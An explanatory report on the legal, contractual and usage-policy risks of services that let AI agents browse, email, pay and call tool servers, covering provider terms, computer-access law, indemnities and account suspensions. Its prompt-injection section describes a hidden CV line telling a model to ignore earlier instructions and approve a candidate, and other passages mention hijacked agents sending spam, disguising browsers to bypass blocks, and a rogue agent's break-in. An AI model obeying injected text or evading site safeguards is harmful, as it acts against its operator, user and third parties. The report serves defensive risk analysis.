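# Legal and Platform-Policy Risk of Services That Connect AI Agents to the Internet and External Servers

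## Connected agent services and the parties behind them

A connected agent service lets a language model, a program that reads and produces text, act on the internet for a person. A chatbot can draft a complaint to an airline, but a connected agent can also log in to the airline's website, file the complaint and email the passenger a copy. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop and uses software tools to take actions such as clicking, sending, buying or running code. The operator is the business or person that builds or runs the service, and the end user is the person who gives the agent its task. Many operators rent a model instead of training their own. They rent it from a model provider, a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google that supplies the model under contract.

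That contract covers two companies, but the agent's actions affect many others, such as the owner of a website it accesses, a shop it buys from, or a stranger who receives its email. Most of the legal difficulty comes from these third parties.

### How the agent acts

A language model cannot click or send anything. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out who does what:

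1. The operator's software sends the model the user's task and a list of tools, with the form that a request for each tool must take.
2. The model returns a structured request. It names a tool and fills in the details, for example "send email" with an address, a subject and a text.
3. The operator's software carries out the request.
4. The software sends the result back to the model, together with the conversation so far.
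5. The model returns another request, and the cycle repeats, or it returns a final answer and the loop ends.

Step 3 matters most for the law because code that the operator wrote sits between the model's output and the outside world. That code can refuse a request, hold it until the user approves, or record it, so an operator will struggle to argue that the model acted alone. Tools that the provider runs itself are an exception. Anthropic executes web searches, page downloads and some code on its own servers, sometimes several in a row, and the operator usually learns what ran only when the response arrives.

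A browser fits into the same loop. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes how, at each step, the software turns the current web page into something the model can read, the model returns actions such as "navigate", "click" or "type", and the software performs them. If the user has signed in to a site, the browser holds a cookie, a string of characters that the site issued at sign-in and checks on every later visit. This signed-in state is called a session, and anything the agent does during it appears to the site to come from the user.

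A tool server is an external server that offers an agent data or actions directly, such as a calendar to read or a database to search, instead of through web pages made for people. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for these connections. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that works with the model, so in a connected agent service it is normally the operator's software. It creates one client, a small connector, for each server. It also decides which connections to permit and handles the user's consent.

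Under the protocol's design principles, a server receives only the context it needs. The full conversation stays with the host, and no server can see into another. This protection is limited, because anything the model puts into a request, such as a home address, goes to the owner of the tool server. A server can also reply with a request for more input, including from the user or the model. Anyone can run a server, either on the user's own computer or on a remote machine.

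### Prompt injection

Web pages, messages and tool results all reach the model as text, and some of it comes from people with bad intentions. Prompt injection is text placed in one of these sources that makes an agent follow a stranger's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so.

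The title compares prompt injection with an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Engineers learned to prevent that attack because a database can keep commands apart from data. A language model does not separate the two. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text in front of it, whoever wrote that text. David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using its powers on the outsider's behalf. David C's advice is to limit what a tricked agent can do, and to consider leaving language models out of any system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

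A successful injection makes the agent do something that neither the operator nor the user wanted. Often nobody can find the culprit, so the loss will probably fall on someone else in the chain. The operator will probably also have trouble arguing that such an attack was unforeseeable after a government security agency has published so plain a warning.

### An example service

A hypothetical small company has 2,000 subscribers. Its agent can browse websites while logged in as the subscriber, send email, pay by card and connect to any tool server the subscriber names. The company rents its model from a provider. It could build the browser part in two ways.

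In the local version, the agent works in a browser on the subscriber's own computer, as it does in Comet, the AI company Perplexity's browser. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group and four other organisations filed in court in support of Perplexity, describes how Comet works. The browser fetches pages and stores the password and cookies on the user's machine. An assistant inside the browser sends the user's instructions and some page content to Perplexity's servers, which work out the next action but never contact the website. The example company's servers would likewise receive parts of the pages a subscriber visits, while the website would receive a connection from the subscriber's computer.

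In the hosted version, the browser runs on the company's machines. OpenAI sells such a service, and its *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains how the service handles logins. The remote browser keeps its cookies separate from those on the user's device. The user types a password into a secure form that passes it to the remote browser and hides it from the model. The user stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires, and the agent can keep working after the user closes the computer. A small company that copied this design would hold live sessions for as many as 2,000 people, including sessions for email and bank accounts. Someone who stole the cookies might be able to get into those accounts without the passwords.

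An operator has to know both where an agent's browser runs and whose logins it uses, because one does not always determine the other. The browser inside ChatGPT's desktop app runs on the user's computer but does not share the logins in the user's Chrome browser. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* directs people who need those logins to a separate Chrome extension. Anthropic lets users copy cookies from their ordinary browser into the agent's separate one, so that the agent starts out signed in.

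The location already matters legally. In August 2026, the appeals court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* relied on the fact that Comet's traffic to Amazon passed through the user's computer. A note on the ruling by the law firm Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), concludes that agents that do not relay traffic through the customer's machine carry more risk. On that reading, the hosted version is the riskier of the two.

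### Who controls what, and who knows what

Six parties can have a stake in a single action by the example company's agent.

| Party | What it controls | What it knows |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model, the rules for its use, and the operator's access to it | The text that goes into and comes out of the model |
| Operator (the company) | Which tools the agent has, which requests go through, what the service records | The subscriber's identity, the task, and the requests and results its software handles |
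| End user (the subscriber) | The task, the accounts and card the agent may use, any approvals | What the task was meant to achieve, but often not which pages the agent read |
| Third-party site | Its terms, its accounts and its technical blocks | The requests that reach it, but not the task behind them |
| Tool-server owner | What the server returns, and what happens to the data it receives | The requests sent to that server, but not the rest of the conversation |
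| Injured outsider | Nothing in the chain | The harm, and perhaps little about its cause |

A third-party site is any website or online account, run by someone else, that the agent visits or acts on. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, notes that site owners may have no relationship with an agent's developer and no way to negotiate or check terms with it. The web's existing signal, a robots.txt file listing what automated visitors should leave alone, dates from the time of search-engine crawlers. Some providers now identify their agents. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the cloud browser cryptographically signs its requests so that a site can verify that they come from ChatGPT. The site's owner can then admit or block the agent, but still does not learn what the user asked for.

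The operator is in the best position to stop a bad action because its software has the task, the subscriber's identity and the model's request together before it sends anything out. I expect courts and regulators to notice this.

The table omits the agent because it is not a legal party. It owns nothing, and nobody can collect a judgment from it. The law has to treat its actions as those of a particular person or company, which is called attribution. In the example service, the candidates usually include the company that built the agent and the subscriber who set it to work.

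### Four sources of risk

The model provider's contract applies from the first request. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the operator responsible for all activity under its account, including misuse by a subscriber. The terms also incorporate Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which sets out what people may use its models for and requires whoever builds or deploys an agent to ensure that its actions through tools, browsers and connected systems comply. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* bans, among other uses, entering another person's account with stored credentials and without authorization. The typical sanction is loss of access to the model, though penalties range from a warning to termination. If an outsider sues Anthropic over a use that broke the policy, the operator must also defend the claim and pay any judgment. The contract usually caps liability at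 the previous 12 months' fees, but that cap does not apply to this duty.

Using a third-party site can raise issues under both its terms of service, a contract the site offers to visitors, and computer-access law, which can apply to people who never agreed to any terms. The main federal statute in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and California's counterpart is the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). According to Cooley's summary, a company that sues under the CFAA must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or beyond it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Authorization means permission to enter a system or account, and an important question is whether it must come from the account holder, the system's owner or both. Site owners often want an injunction,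 a court order to stop. The CFAA is also a criminal statute.

Private claims for loss can come from anyone the agent harms, such as a subscriber whose card paid for the wrong flight, a merchant left with a cancelled order, or a company whose files the agent deleted. These claims rest on contract or on tort, the law of civil wrongs such as carelessness, and the usual sanction is damages, which is money to compensate for the loss. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, because companies would otherwise have a reason to replace staff with software to avoid responsibility for mistakes. I find the argument persuasive for a company's own chatbot, but less useful for a connected service, where the company and the subscriber can each say that the other deployed the agent. Liability is even harder to assign when no human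 requested the act. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, reported in August that nobody could yet say who is liable for a break-in of that kind, which is the problem behind the California suit against OpenAI.

Public regulation covers the laws that authorities enforce, including those on data protection, consumer protection, payments and, more recently, AI. A regulator can act without having a contract with the operator, and often without proving that any individual lost money. It can impose fines, which go to the state rather than to victims, and order a company to change or stop what it does. Only some of these laws exempt small businesses, so having 2,000 subscribers does not in itself protect an operator.

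The sanctions also differ in speed and in what someone must prove. A provider can act fastest. Anthropic may suspend an operator on a reasonable belief that one of its users is breaking the rules, without going to court or compensating the operator for lost business. A full suspension would stop the agent for all 2,000 subscribers unless the company had a second provider ready. A court must grant an injunction, which may bar the agent from only one website. Fines follow an investigation, and damages usually come last, after a claimant has proved fault and loss or the parties have settled.

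One act can create several of these risks. Suppose a shop blocks automated visitors and the company's software disguises the agent's browser to get past the block. The shop may sue for breach of its terms or under computer-access law. If the disguised agent then misuses customers' personal data, a regulator may investigate. Anthropic also forbids the use of its models to circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms, so the company could lose access to its model before any court rules on the dispute with the shop.

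## Checking a service against the model providers' usage policies

A company that rents a model agrees to a business contract, which covers price, liability and termination; a usage policy, which limits what anyone may do with the model; and service terms, which add rules for particular features. Providers revise all of these, so a check before launch starts with the date of each document.

Anthropic prints no date on its Usage Policy. However, ConductAtlas, which archives and compares versions of companies' terms, saved a copy in October 2026 that gives 12 November 2026 as the effective date. That version is therefore the one in force in early December. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Its *Service terms* (2026) date from 13 November and prevail over the main agreement where the two conflict. Developers who use Google's Gemini models accept the *Gemini API Additional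 Terms of Service* (2026). An API is the connection through which an operator's software sends requests to the model. Google's terms date from 23 March and had not changed when ConductAtlas last captured them on 21 October. They require compliance with Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

A check done last year may now be wrong. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited its rules on human review to consumer-facing uses and exempted dealings between businesses. The current text doesn't include that exemption, so a company that sells agents to other firms and relied on it needs to check its service again.

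### Responsibility for the agent's actions

The Usage Policy covers everyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's models, including people who use them through another company's product. The example company and its 2,000 subscribers therefore all count as users. The company is responsible for what its agent does, and Anthropic makes no exception for an agent that a stranger has hijacked. If a hidden instruction on a web page makes the agent send 5,000 spam emails, the company has probably broken the policy, even though neither it nor the subscriber wanted the emails sent.

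Google makes the developer "solely responsible" for what an agentic service does. The developer has to decide whether the service suits the task, authorize its connections to data and other systems, and supervise it in real use. Google's terms for Gemini Enterprise, which includes ready-made agents for businesses, divide responsibility the same way.

Under the May 2025 text of its Services Agreement, OpenAI holds customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, including that of people who reach the model through a customer's application. The Service Terms add rules for two of OpenAI's own products, apps and Dots. Apps let ChatGPT exchange data with an outside website or program. The user is solely responsible for actions taken through an app, and OpenAI disclaims responsibility for the user's data once an outside company has it. Dots are personal agents that OpenAI runs for its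 subscribers. A Dots user decides what access and authority the agent gets, must supervise it in proportion to the possible consequences, and is responsible for what it does, including any purchases.

The rules on apps and Dots do not govern the example company's agent, which reaches the model through the API. They would matter if the company also published its service as an app inside ChatGPT. Its developers would then have to accept further OpenAI terms that forbid them to initiate or facilitate money transfers and investment transactions. These terms clearly prohibit bank transfers. It is less clear whether an ordinary card purchase counts as one of the "other financial" transactions on the same list, so the company should ask before it builds the feature.

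If the company copied the Dots clause into its own subscriber terms, it could shift some losses to the subscriber, but it would still have the same obligations to the provider.

### How a shop's terms enter the model contract

Anthropic bans the use of its models to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". OpenAI's and Google's usage policies contain no rule this direct. Anthropic's rule may be the hardest one in any of the documents for a browsing agent to follow.

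Suppose a shop's terms forbid purchases by automated programs. The subscriber accepted those terms on opening an account, but the company never did, so the shop may have no contract claim against the company. The agent then buys a pair of shoes there. The consequences for the model contract follow in four steps:

1. The purchase breaks the shop's terms.
2. If that amounts to circumventing them, it is also a prohibited use of Claude.
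3. The company is then in breach of its own contract with Anthropic, which includes the Usage Policy.
4. Anthropic may suspend the company, and the company's duty to defend Anthropic applies if the shop sues over the purchase.

The first three steps can happen without the shop suing the company or proving a loss. A complaint to Anthropic might be enough.

The result depends largely on step 2, because the policy does not define "circumvent". On a narrow reading, the agent must get around a barrier, for example by posing as a human visitor or by solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. The clause's place in a list of fraudulent and abusive practices supports this reading. On a broad reading, doing anything a site's terms forbid is circumvention. The word "terms" supports the broad reading, since a term that is not technically enforced can only be circumvented by ignoring it.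 An agent that identifies itself openly and shops on a site that forbids agents in its terms but does not block them would comply on the narrow reading and violate the policy on the broad one.

Because Anthropic can suspend a customer on a reasonable belief alone, the company should plan for the broad reading. Its software would then refuse to act on sites whose terms ban agents, and would never disguise the browser or solve a CAPTCHA.

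Switching providers would reduce this risk but not remove it. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement forbids uses that violate third parties' rights, and a shop could argue that these include its rights under a contract with the subscriber. Google bans content that facilitates abuse of other companies' services or violates others' rights.

### Ordinary applications and model-access intermediaries

Since 20 November, OpenAI has required advance review and approval for any "model-access intermediary platform" or other service that lets third parties directly access its models. An application does not need approval "solely because" it uses the models to run its own features.

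The policy does not define direct access, but other terms in the contract help clarify it. The May 2025 text of OpenAI's Services Agreement lets customers build the models into their own applications and offer those applications to end users, but it forbids them to resell or lease access to their accounts. Together, these terms distinguish selling a product that uses a model from selling the use of the model itself.

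A subscriber who types "move my flight to Thursday" is using a product. The company's software adds its own instructions, supplies the tools, applies limits and returns a changed booking. The company would become an intermediary if it gave subscribers a web address to which their own programs could send any prompt and receive the model's raw answer. Several designs fall between these two:

- A chat window with a menu of models and no tools is an application in form, but the subscriber gets little besides the model. It is close enough to the line to justify asking OpenAI.
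- If the company offers its agent as a tool server that other firms' agents can call, the answer probably depends on whether it performs defined tasks or passes prompts through unchanged.
- A developer mode that exposes the model could turn the whole service into an intermediary. The word "solely" means that an application's other features do not excuse it.

The last design is the easiest to overlook because the company might add such a mode a year after launch without anyone rereading the policy.

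Subscribers who supply their own API keys to a service may breach OpenAI's May 2025 agreement. An API key is a secret string that identifies the account to bill. The agreement bans the transfer of keys to or from a third party, and pasting a key into the service's settings page may count as a transfer.

Anthropic's Commercial Terms similarly allow a customer to power its own products with Claude but not to resell the service without approval. The Usage Policy also bans unauthorized methods of reselling or proxying (passing on requests for someone else). Anthropic's examples are services that route requests through consumer subscriptions and services that misrepresent which program is making the request. The example company must therefore pay for API access itself rather than run each subscriber's tasks through that subscriber's personal Claude plan.

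Anthropic forbids customers from using its services to build "a competing product or service", which is a concern for any general-purpose agent because Anthropic sells agents that browse the web. Read literally, the ban might cover the example company. Enforcement against a small browsing service seems unlikely, because the same contract expressly permits customers to power their own products, and a reading that outlawed most agent start-ups would make that permission nearly worthless. A company whose whole business depends on one provider may still want written confirmation that its product is allowed. The corresponding restriction in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement is narrower and covers only using outputs to develop competing models.

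### Human review

All three providers require a person to be involved in some uses, but they differ on which uses and who that person must be.

Anthropic requires human review of AI recommendations in 11 areas: legal, medical, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status. A qualified person must meaningfully review the recommendation, with the power to change it, before it reaches someone who might rely on it or before anyone acts on it. A reviewer is qualified if they have the training or experience to evaluate that kind of output, and a licence where the law requires one. The person affected must also learn that AI produced the recommendation.

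A subscriber's own approval will often fail this test. Suppose a subscriber asks the agent to log in to a patient portal, read some blood-test results and say whether to change the dose of a medicine. The subscriber can click "approve" but isn't trained to judge the answer. With Claude, a qualified clinician would have to review it first. OpenAI's policy has much the same effect, because it bans tools that provide tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Google does not allow its API to provide medical advice at all. Under all three policies, the agent could fetch the results and explain in general terms what the test measures, although on Gemini the company would have to take care that the explanation did not come close to advice.

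In other cases the subscriber is the qualified person. A restaurant owner who uses the agent to rank applications for a cook's job, for example, presumably knows how to judge cooks. The owner has to review the ranking properly before rejecting anyone and tell the applicants that AI was used.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies differ most on actions that carry out a decision someone has already made. If a subscriber asks which of three funds to sell, the agent's answer is a personalized investment recommendation, and Anthropic requires qualified review. If the subscriber has already chosen the fund and tells the agent to sell 50 units, Anthropic's review rule does not apply, because it excludes carrying out a person's decision. OpenAI's rule can apply to that sale, because its current *Usage policies* ban automating high-stakes "actions" without human review. OpenAI explains that these include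 transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or other consequential interests. The October 2025 version of the rule referred to "high-stakes decisions" instead.

That change of one word matters a great deal for a connected agent because most of its work is submitting forms. Filing a benefits application or accepting a lease now needs human review even if the subscriber decided on it beforehand. OpenAI does not say who must review the action, so showing the subscriber the completed form and waiting for approval is probably enough. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) goes further and tells users not to automate stock trading or other investment transactions. That guidance covers OpenAI's own product and not the API, but an operator should not expect much more freedom for a similar feature.

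Google bans automated decisions that materially harm a person's rights, in domains such as employment and finance, unless a human supervises them. Its API terms also forbid developers from automatically bypassing requests for human confirmation, so when the model's response includes such a request, the operator's code must show it to a person. An "approve everything" switch in the subscriber's settings would probably break this rule.

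A company that wants to be able to change providers needs controls that satisfy all of their policies. It needs an approval screen for consequential actions, and it must either have professionals review personalized advice in the sensitive areas or refuse to give it. For a company with 2,000 subscribers, refusal is likely to be much cheaper. A single task will sometimes include both ordinary work and restricted advice. A message to an airline about a lost suitcase is ordinary correspondence, but if the agent also tells the passenger how much compensation the law provides, it is giving advice on legal rights.

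### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Consumer-facing agents that communicate directly with external users must disclose that they are AI. Anthropic accepts a notice at the start of each chat session or in the product's interface, and the notice does not have to name Claude. The Commercial Terms also require the company running the service to warn subscribers not to rely on factual statements in the model's output without checking them.

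A stranger who gets an email from the agent sees neither notice. The stranger may or may not be an "external user". Anthropic defines users as people who submit inputs, and someone who only receives an email submits none. The definition may fit once the stranger replies and the agent reads the reply. A separate rule removes most of the doubt by banning impersonation and fake personas that convince people they are dealing with a human. An email written as if the subscriber had typed it comes close to breaking that rule, at least if the recipient asks and the agent denies being a machine.

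OpenAI's Usage Policies ban deceit and impersonation but don't set a disclosure rule for applications. In its guidance for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI counts concealing the role of AI as misleading people. Google bans claiming that content was created solely by a human, if the purpose is to deceive. A line at the foot of each email, such as "Sent by an AI assistant for Maria Lopez", is easy to add and would satisfy all of these rules.

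### The rules side by side

A company can also run an open-weight model on its own machines. The weights of such a model, the numbers it learns in training, are available to download. The company then has no API account that a provider could suspend, but the model still comes with a licence. For example, Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers a family of downloadable health models and any models that others derive from them. It forbids users to let anyone else do what it prohibits, so a company that offered such a model to 2,000 subscribers would have to police their use itself. These health models would be an odd choice for a shopping agent, and licences vary, so the company needs to read the licence for the model it picks.

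| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, Gemini API | Google, downloadable health models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the agent's acts | Whoever builds or deploys the agent | The customer, for everything done through its account or application | The developer alone | Whoever uses the model or lets others use it |
| What needs approval | Reselling Claude; training a model on its outputs | Giving third parties direct access to models; national-security and law-enforcement uses | Possibly, applications with looser safety settings | Depends on the accompanying terms of use |
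| What needs a human | Recommendations in 11 high-risk areas; some control of physical equipment | High-stakes actions in sensitive areas; advice that requires a licence | Harmful decisions in high-risk domains; every confirmation the service requests | Depends on the accompanying terms and on health law |
| Outright bans relevant to agents | Circumventing other platforms' terms; tracking people without consent; spam | Real-money gambling; political campaigning and lobbying; spam | Medical advice; services likely to attract under-18s; spam | Infringing others' rights; dangerous, illegal or malicious activities |

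Anthropic's help-centre list adds detail to the first column. It includes running several accounts to get past a platform's safeguards, manipulating online polls, generating artificial likes and comments, and filing abuse reports in bulk. Subscribers could ask for some of these in innocent-sounding ways. For example, if a seller allows two tickets per customer, an agent that responds to "Get me six tickets" by opening three accounts risks a ban. The list only illustrates the Usage Policy, so an activity missing from it may still be prohibited.

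### Indemnities and liability caps

An indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of a claim that someone else brings. The providers and their customers each give one, but the customers' indemnity covers much more.

Anthropic's customers must cover claims over uses that break the policy, and also any third-party claim against Anthropic that relates to their inputs, even if they broke no rule. An agent sends the model the text of every page it reads, so if a publisher sued Anthropic over articles that the example company's agent had copied into its requests, the company would probably have to take over the defence. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement is broader, requiring the customer to cover claims related to its application, whether or not the application broke a rule, and to pay reasonable lawyers' fees.

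In return, the providers cover little besides intellectual property claims. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to pay for a wrongly booked flight or a deleted file. Anthropic will defend a customer against a claim that its authorized, paid use of Claude infringes intellectual property rights, but not to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's inputs or from combining Claude with other companies' technology or content. OpenAI has a similar exclusion for output that a customer uses in combination with other companies' products, and it excludes beta features from its indemnities. Because a connected agent combines a model with other people's websites and servers in nearly every task, these promises protect its operator less than they protect a company that only generates text.

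Suppose the example company pays its provider $60,000 a year. If the provider breaks the contract and causes $200,000 of direct loss, the company can normally recover no more than $60,000, and nothing for lost profits. If a shop wins $200,000 from the provider in a lawsuit over the agent's conduct, and the company's indemnity covers the claim, the company owes the full amount because the cap does not apply. OpenAI replaced its May 2025 agreement on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas' summary of the new agreement includes the same 12-month cap and exclusion of indirect losses, but an operator should check the indemnity clause in the version it accepted.

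### Verdicts on the example service

The business model is acceptable. The company sells a product with tools and limits, pays for its own API access and gives nobody direct access to the model, so it should not need OpenAI's approval as an intermediary. But it has to control who signs up, because Anthropic forbids access from outside its supported regions and Google forbids services that people under 18 are likely to use. Admitting only adults in supported countries is the simplest way to satisfy both rules.

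Browsing while logged in as the subscriber is allowed on sites that accept agents. On sites whose terms ban agents, the company should treat such browsing as prohibited when it uses Claude. The subscriber must also have the right to use the account. Someone who hands over a former partner's password is asking for unauthorized access, and a request to check the former partner's social media every morning would be tracking without consent. None of these policies distinguishes between a browser on the subscriber's computer and one on the company's machines, so hosting the browser doesn't change what is allowed.

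Sending email is allowed if the company adds the AI notice and limits volume. The limit prevents spam, which all three providers ban, and reduces the damage a hijacked agent can do. Political messages need more care. In 2025, Anthropic dropped its blanket ban on lobbying and campaign content, and its current policy targets automated messages sent to officials at scale that hide their artificial origin. OpenAI still prohibits lobbying and political campaigning, but it lists them under a rule against manipulating and deceiving people. A subscriber's single letter to a local representative is therefore probably acceptable under both policies, though a tool that writes to 500 legislators risks violating OpenAI's.

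Paying by card is fine for everyday shopping. The company should block gambling sites if it uses OpenAI's models. It should also block investment purchases, whichever provider it uses, unless it is prepared to build the review process. The subscriber should approve each payment that has serious consequences, such as a deposit on a flat, because a general permission given at sign-up would not amount to reviewing that payment.

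The feature that connects the agent to any tool server a subscriber names fails the usage-policy check as designed, because the company would be promising its provider that the agent's actions comply on systems the company has never examined. If a subscriber connected a smart-home server, the agent might only switch on a lamp, and Anthropic exempts household devices if the worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience. But the agent might also disarm an alarm without human approval, which is a high-risk physical action for which a qualified individual must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The company could keep the feature by approving servers one at a time, or by letting unknown servers supply information while blocking any request that would change something. Anthropic has separate rules for software listed in its own directories, but the company would still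 be responsible for what its agent does with a listed tool.

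## How model providers suspend and cut off services

Model providers use software to look for breaches of their usage policies, and staff may then review what it flags. The methods in OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) include classifiers (programs that sort text by the kind of rule it may break), blocklists and reports from outsiders. If an agent opens a page about hacking, the page might count against a subscriber who only asked for a summary of it.

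### From a warning to termination

Anthropic may respond to a suspected violation by warning the user or by throttling (slowing), limiting, suspending or ending access. The policy does not require Anthropic to start with a warning. Its software may also refuse a single request, but a refusal alone does not mean that anyone broke a rule. For API customers, Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* bases warnings on the level of violating activity across the whole account, so violations by any of the example company's 2,000 subscribers would count toward the same total.

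OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, gives a timetable for GPT-5 and later models:

1. A classifier sorts each request by risk.
2. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning.
3. If such requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the customer's access to the model.

OpenAI runs extra checks for hacking on models that it rates as High or Critical for cybersecurity (*Cybersecurity checks*). If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access while it reviews the traffic. The company says the checks will sometimes flag legitimate security work.

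Google reserves the right to suspend a customer's whole Google Account, not only access to the model, for severe or repeated violations of its AI policies, according to a passage that ConductAtlas quotes. A small company that keeps its email and staff logins in that account could lose them when it needs to write an appeal.

### Notice, reasons and appeals

An operator should not count on a warning or a full explanation before a suspension.

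| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before suspension | Possible, but not guaranteed | Part of the usual API process |
| Notice of suspension | "Reasonable efforts" to give written notice | "May" notify |
| Reasons | No commitment to give any for a suspension | "May" give details and reasons |
| Appeal | A form that the customer must log in to reach | Email or the support team |
| Duration | Until the customer cures the cause, if that is possible | Seven days for temporary cybersecurity limits, unless support lifts them sooner |

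Anthropic's Commercial Terms require it to give a customer more information when it terminates the contract for a breach than when it suspends the service. To terminate for breach, Anthropic must give 30 days' notice, describe the breach and give the customer a chance to fix it. It can also terminate without any breach on 30 days' notice. It can suspend the service immediately, with no maximum length.

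Formal dispute procedures are too slow to help during an outage. The parties must first try to settle informally, and they can go to arbitration only 45 days after one side gives notice of the dispute. Either side may ask for an injunction sooner, but a small company would have to pay lawyers to seek one while its service was down.

An appeal against a ban competes with many others. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, up from the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months and the 690,000 for the first half of 2025. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, about 2,200 a day, and won 42,000. The success rate was roughly 11%, up from about 3% in the second half of 2025, possibly because Anthropic made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously. The rate is weak evidence about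 bans in general, because there were only about 3.5% as many appeals as bans.

The totals do not separate business customers from individuals, or fraud and break-ins from sign-ups in unsupported countries, so they can't show how many of the banned accounts ran agents. Reports on particular cases give a better idea of the conduct. Antara's *AI Gone Wrong* describes an OpenAI threat report on ChatGPT accounts the company banned over links to scams, propaganda and cybercrime.

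### Two mistaken suspensions

On Friday 17 April 2026, Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts at the company Belo. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), the suspension email gave no details of the alleged violation, and the only way to appeal was a Google Form. Belo's staff lost their conversation histories and the integrations they used daily. Belo's chief executive, Patricio Molina, complained publicly, and the accounts were restored after 15 hours. The only apparent explanation was that the suspension had been a false positive. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have restored the accounts as quickly without the publicity, which a company with 2,000 subscribers might not be able to attract.

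OpenAI made a similar mistake, acknowledging on its status page that an issue had caused it to suspend some users incorrectly. Pulsetic (2026), a service that tracks outages, reports that the incident occurred on 5 June and lasted under three hours. Appeals do not always catch such errors. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Account Deactivated*, a user who suspected a bug complained that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation. OpenAI's support account confirmed that a known issue had deactivated some accounts by mistake and asked for a support ticket.

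### The OpenClaw subscription dispute

The best-documented cut-off concerned how users paid for Claude. OpenClaw is a popular open-source tool for running agents continuously. Many users ran it on a Claude subscription, which can cost as little as $20 a month, instead of paying Anthropic's API for each request. They connected the two with an OAuth token, a credential that lets a program act under a user's account once the user has signed in.

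Hongkiat's *Anthropic Just Closed the OpenClaw Subscription Loophole* (2026) reports that Anthropic quietly blocked some of these connections in January 2026. The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that on 18 February, Anthropic said using subscription tokens in any other product or tool broke its consumer terms. Some users reported disabled accounts. Anthropic replied that "nothing changes" in how customers had been using their accounts and that it would not cancel any accounts.

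The reply left the matter unresolved for developers of such tools. Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* describes documentation that instructed developers to use API keys, regardless of what Anthropic was telling individual customers. OpenCode, another third-party tool, dropped support for Claude subscriptions, citing "anthropic legal requests". Engineer's Codex also found that the terms had technically forbidden the practice since February 2024, although Anthropic had not enforced the rule.

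Enforcement began about six weeks after the clarification. Late on Friday 3 April, Boris Cherny of Anthropic announced that subscriptions would no longer cover third-party agent tools, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). The change took effect at noon Pacific time the next day. Users could keep running OpenClaw on Claude if they bought extra usage or switched to the API, and Anthropic offered each affected subscriber a one-time credit worth a month's subscription. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) put the increase in some users' costs at up to 50 times, which would mean $1,000 a month for a $20 subscriber.

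Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. He and a colleague, Dave Morin, had tried to talk Anthropic out of it, according to heise online's *Anthropic is removing OpenClaw from its Claude subscriptions*.

Anthropic then partly reversed course. In May it planned a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 for agent use. The credit would expire each month and usage would be billed at API rates, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026). Anthropic paused the plan on 15 June. For now, use of third-party apps counts toward a subscriber's ordinary usage limits, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). In October Anthropic added monthly API credits to some of its plans.

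Individuals can apparently run third-party agents on their personal Claude plans again, but an operator still cannot build a service on its customers' plans. A business that had done so in early 2026 would have had to rethink its prices several times in four months.

### Google's bans and OpenAI's open door

Google acted more abruptly. Over the weekend of 21 February 2026, it cut off OpenClaw users who had connected the tool to Antigravity, Google's coding platform. Some of them paid $250 a month, according to VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage, cutting off OpenClaw users*. Varun Mohan of Google DeepMind blamed "malicious usage" that had slowed the service for everyone else, but acknowledged that some of the users had not known they were breaking a rule. Several people said they had lost their entire Google accounts, but Google replied that it had cut off only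 their access to Antigravity.

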